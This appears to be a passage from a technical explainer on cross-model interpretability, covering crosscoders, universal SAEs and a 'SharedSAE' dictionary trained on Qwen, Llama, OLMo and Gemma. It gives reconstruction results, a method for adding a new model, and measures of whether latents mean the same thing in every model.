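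A further experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, tested whether changes in the use of shared features affect accuracy. This student benefited from a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers before distillation. The researchers decoded the change in latent activations caused by this warm-up and added it to a student distilled without it. Accuracy rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent, close to the 21.9 per cent of the student distilled with the warm-up. Subtracting the change from the student with the warm-up lowered its accuracy to 19.2 per cent.

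Assigning the same changes to random latents did not reproduce either effect, so it matters which latents change. The estimates are imprecise because the test had only 100 problems, and the 95 per cent interval for the 2.7-point gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0.

### Three model sizes and ten layers

A crosscoder can also cover several layers of several models, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which layers correspond. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes. Each latent had 30 decoder norms, one for each layer of each model.

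They looked for common patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each profile as a sum of a few basic ones:

$$n_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad a_{ik} \ge 0, \quad p_k \ge 0 .$$

Here $n_i$ is the profile of latent $i$, and $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the basic profiles. One basic profile covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

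The smallest model's middle layers could still share latents with those of the larger models, despite the separate profile. The basic profiles can be added together, so a latent present in the middle layers of all three models could combine the two. The note does not include an analysis of individual latents, which would be needed to find out what the larger models represent differently. The L1 penalty could also exaggerate the difference by removing features that are only weakly present in the smallest model.

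### One dictionary for many model families

A standard crosscoder needs activations from all its models to compute a latent, which is inconvenient if we want to label a dictionary once and then use it on a single model. A universal SAE avoids this by encoding each training batch from the activations of one randomly chosen model. Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activations from the result.

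*SharedSAE* takes a different approach. It gives each model an encoder and a decoder for the same 32,768 numbered latents. If $a_m$ is the vector of latent activations computed by model $m$'s encoder, the models jointly select

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|_2}\Big),$$

the 128 latents with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own activations for the selected latents. Dividing by the length of $a_m$ prevents one model from dominating the choice. Without this step, Gemma accounted for 93 per cent of the total in an early test. For half of the training steps, one random model selects the latents alone, which prepares the encoders for use with a single model. An additional loss requires each model's activations to be recoverable from every other model's latents.

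The researchers trained this dictionary on Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma models with one to two billion parameters and compared it with other methods. "Loss recovered" is 100 per cent if replacing a model's activations with reconstructions leaves its prediction loss unchanged, and zero if the reconstructions are no better than the average activation. The columns without Gemma are averages over the other three models.

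| Dictionary | Variance explained | Without Gemma | Loss recovered | Without Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 83.1% | 81.9% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 79.8% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Universal SAE | 76.0% | 75.1% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Crosscoder | 57.4% | 68.7% | 88.2% | 93.3% |

The crosscoder reconstructed activations worst, largely because it explained only 23 per cent of the variance for Gemma. This may be partly because typical activation sizes differed between the models by a factor of up to about a thousand. With Gemma excluded, the crosscoder still explained less variance than the universal SAE but recovered slightly more of the loss. Kaneko and colleagues likewise found that crosscoder reconstructions can preserve a model's predictions better than SAE reconstructions do. A crosscoder also has only one activation per latent for all four models, whereas *SharedSAE*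 allows four.

To add a new model, the researchers freeze everything they have already trained and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases. The original models select the latents for each piece of text in half of the training steps, and the new model alone selects them in the other half. The old latents keep their numbers and descriptions.

In four tests, the researchers trained the dictionary on three of the models and then added the fourth. On average, the added model's reconstructions explained 98 per cent as much variance as those from its own SAE. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers. Its figure was 97 per cent, but this fell to 43 per cent if the model never selected latents on its own during training.

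Good reconstructions don't guarantee that latent 4,000 means the same thing in every model, so *SharedSAE* checks this in several ways. Let $u_m$ be the number of tokens on which model $m$, working alone, selects a given latent. The effective number of models that use the latent is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m u_m\big)^2}{\sum_m u_m^2} .$$

If the counts are 100, 100, 0 and 0, the result is $200^2/20{,}000 = 2$. Most latents in the shared dictionary scored near the maximum of 4.

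The researchers also compared which latents were active in each model on the same text. When 128 latents were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four, compared with about 50 for the universal SAE. For a typical latent and pair of models, 31.5 of the 50 tokens that activated the latent most strongly were the same. The figure was 28 for the universal SAE and 13.5 for separately trained SAEs with latents matched afterwards. These tests don't apply to a standard crosscoder, because each latent has a single activation shared by all the models, which makes agreement automatic.

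The training loss directly rewards much of this agreement. In an early test, removing the cross-reconstruction loss lowered the correlation between models' activations for the same latent from 0.87 to 0.70. But the results come from new text, with each encoder receiving only its own model's activations. They show that the same quantity can be read from all four models, but not that each model uses it as a single feature.

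Written descriptions that fitted a latent in one model usually fitted it in the others too, but only about 11 per cent of latent-model pairs had a clear enough shared description. Measures of the latents' effects on model output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Features therefore seem to be more consistent across models in when they are present than in how they affect the output.

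The study also shows that a latent can easily look specific to one model when there is too little data. Of the latents that only one model used regularly in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 22 per cent stayed in that group in a sample of 100,000. Another 36 per cent were shared, and the rest fell below the threshold for regular use in every model.
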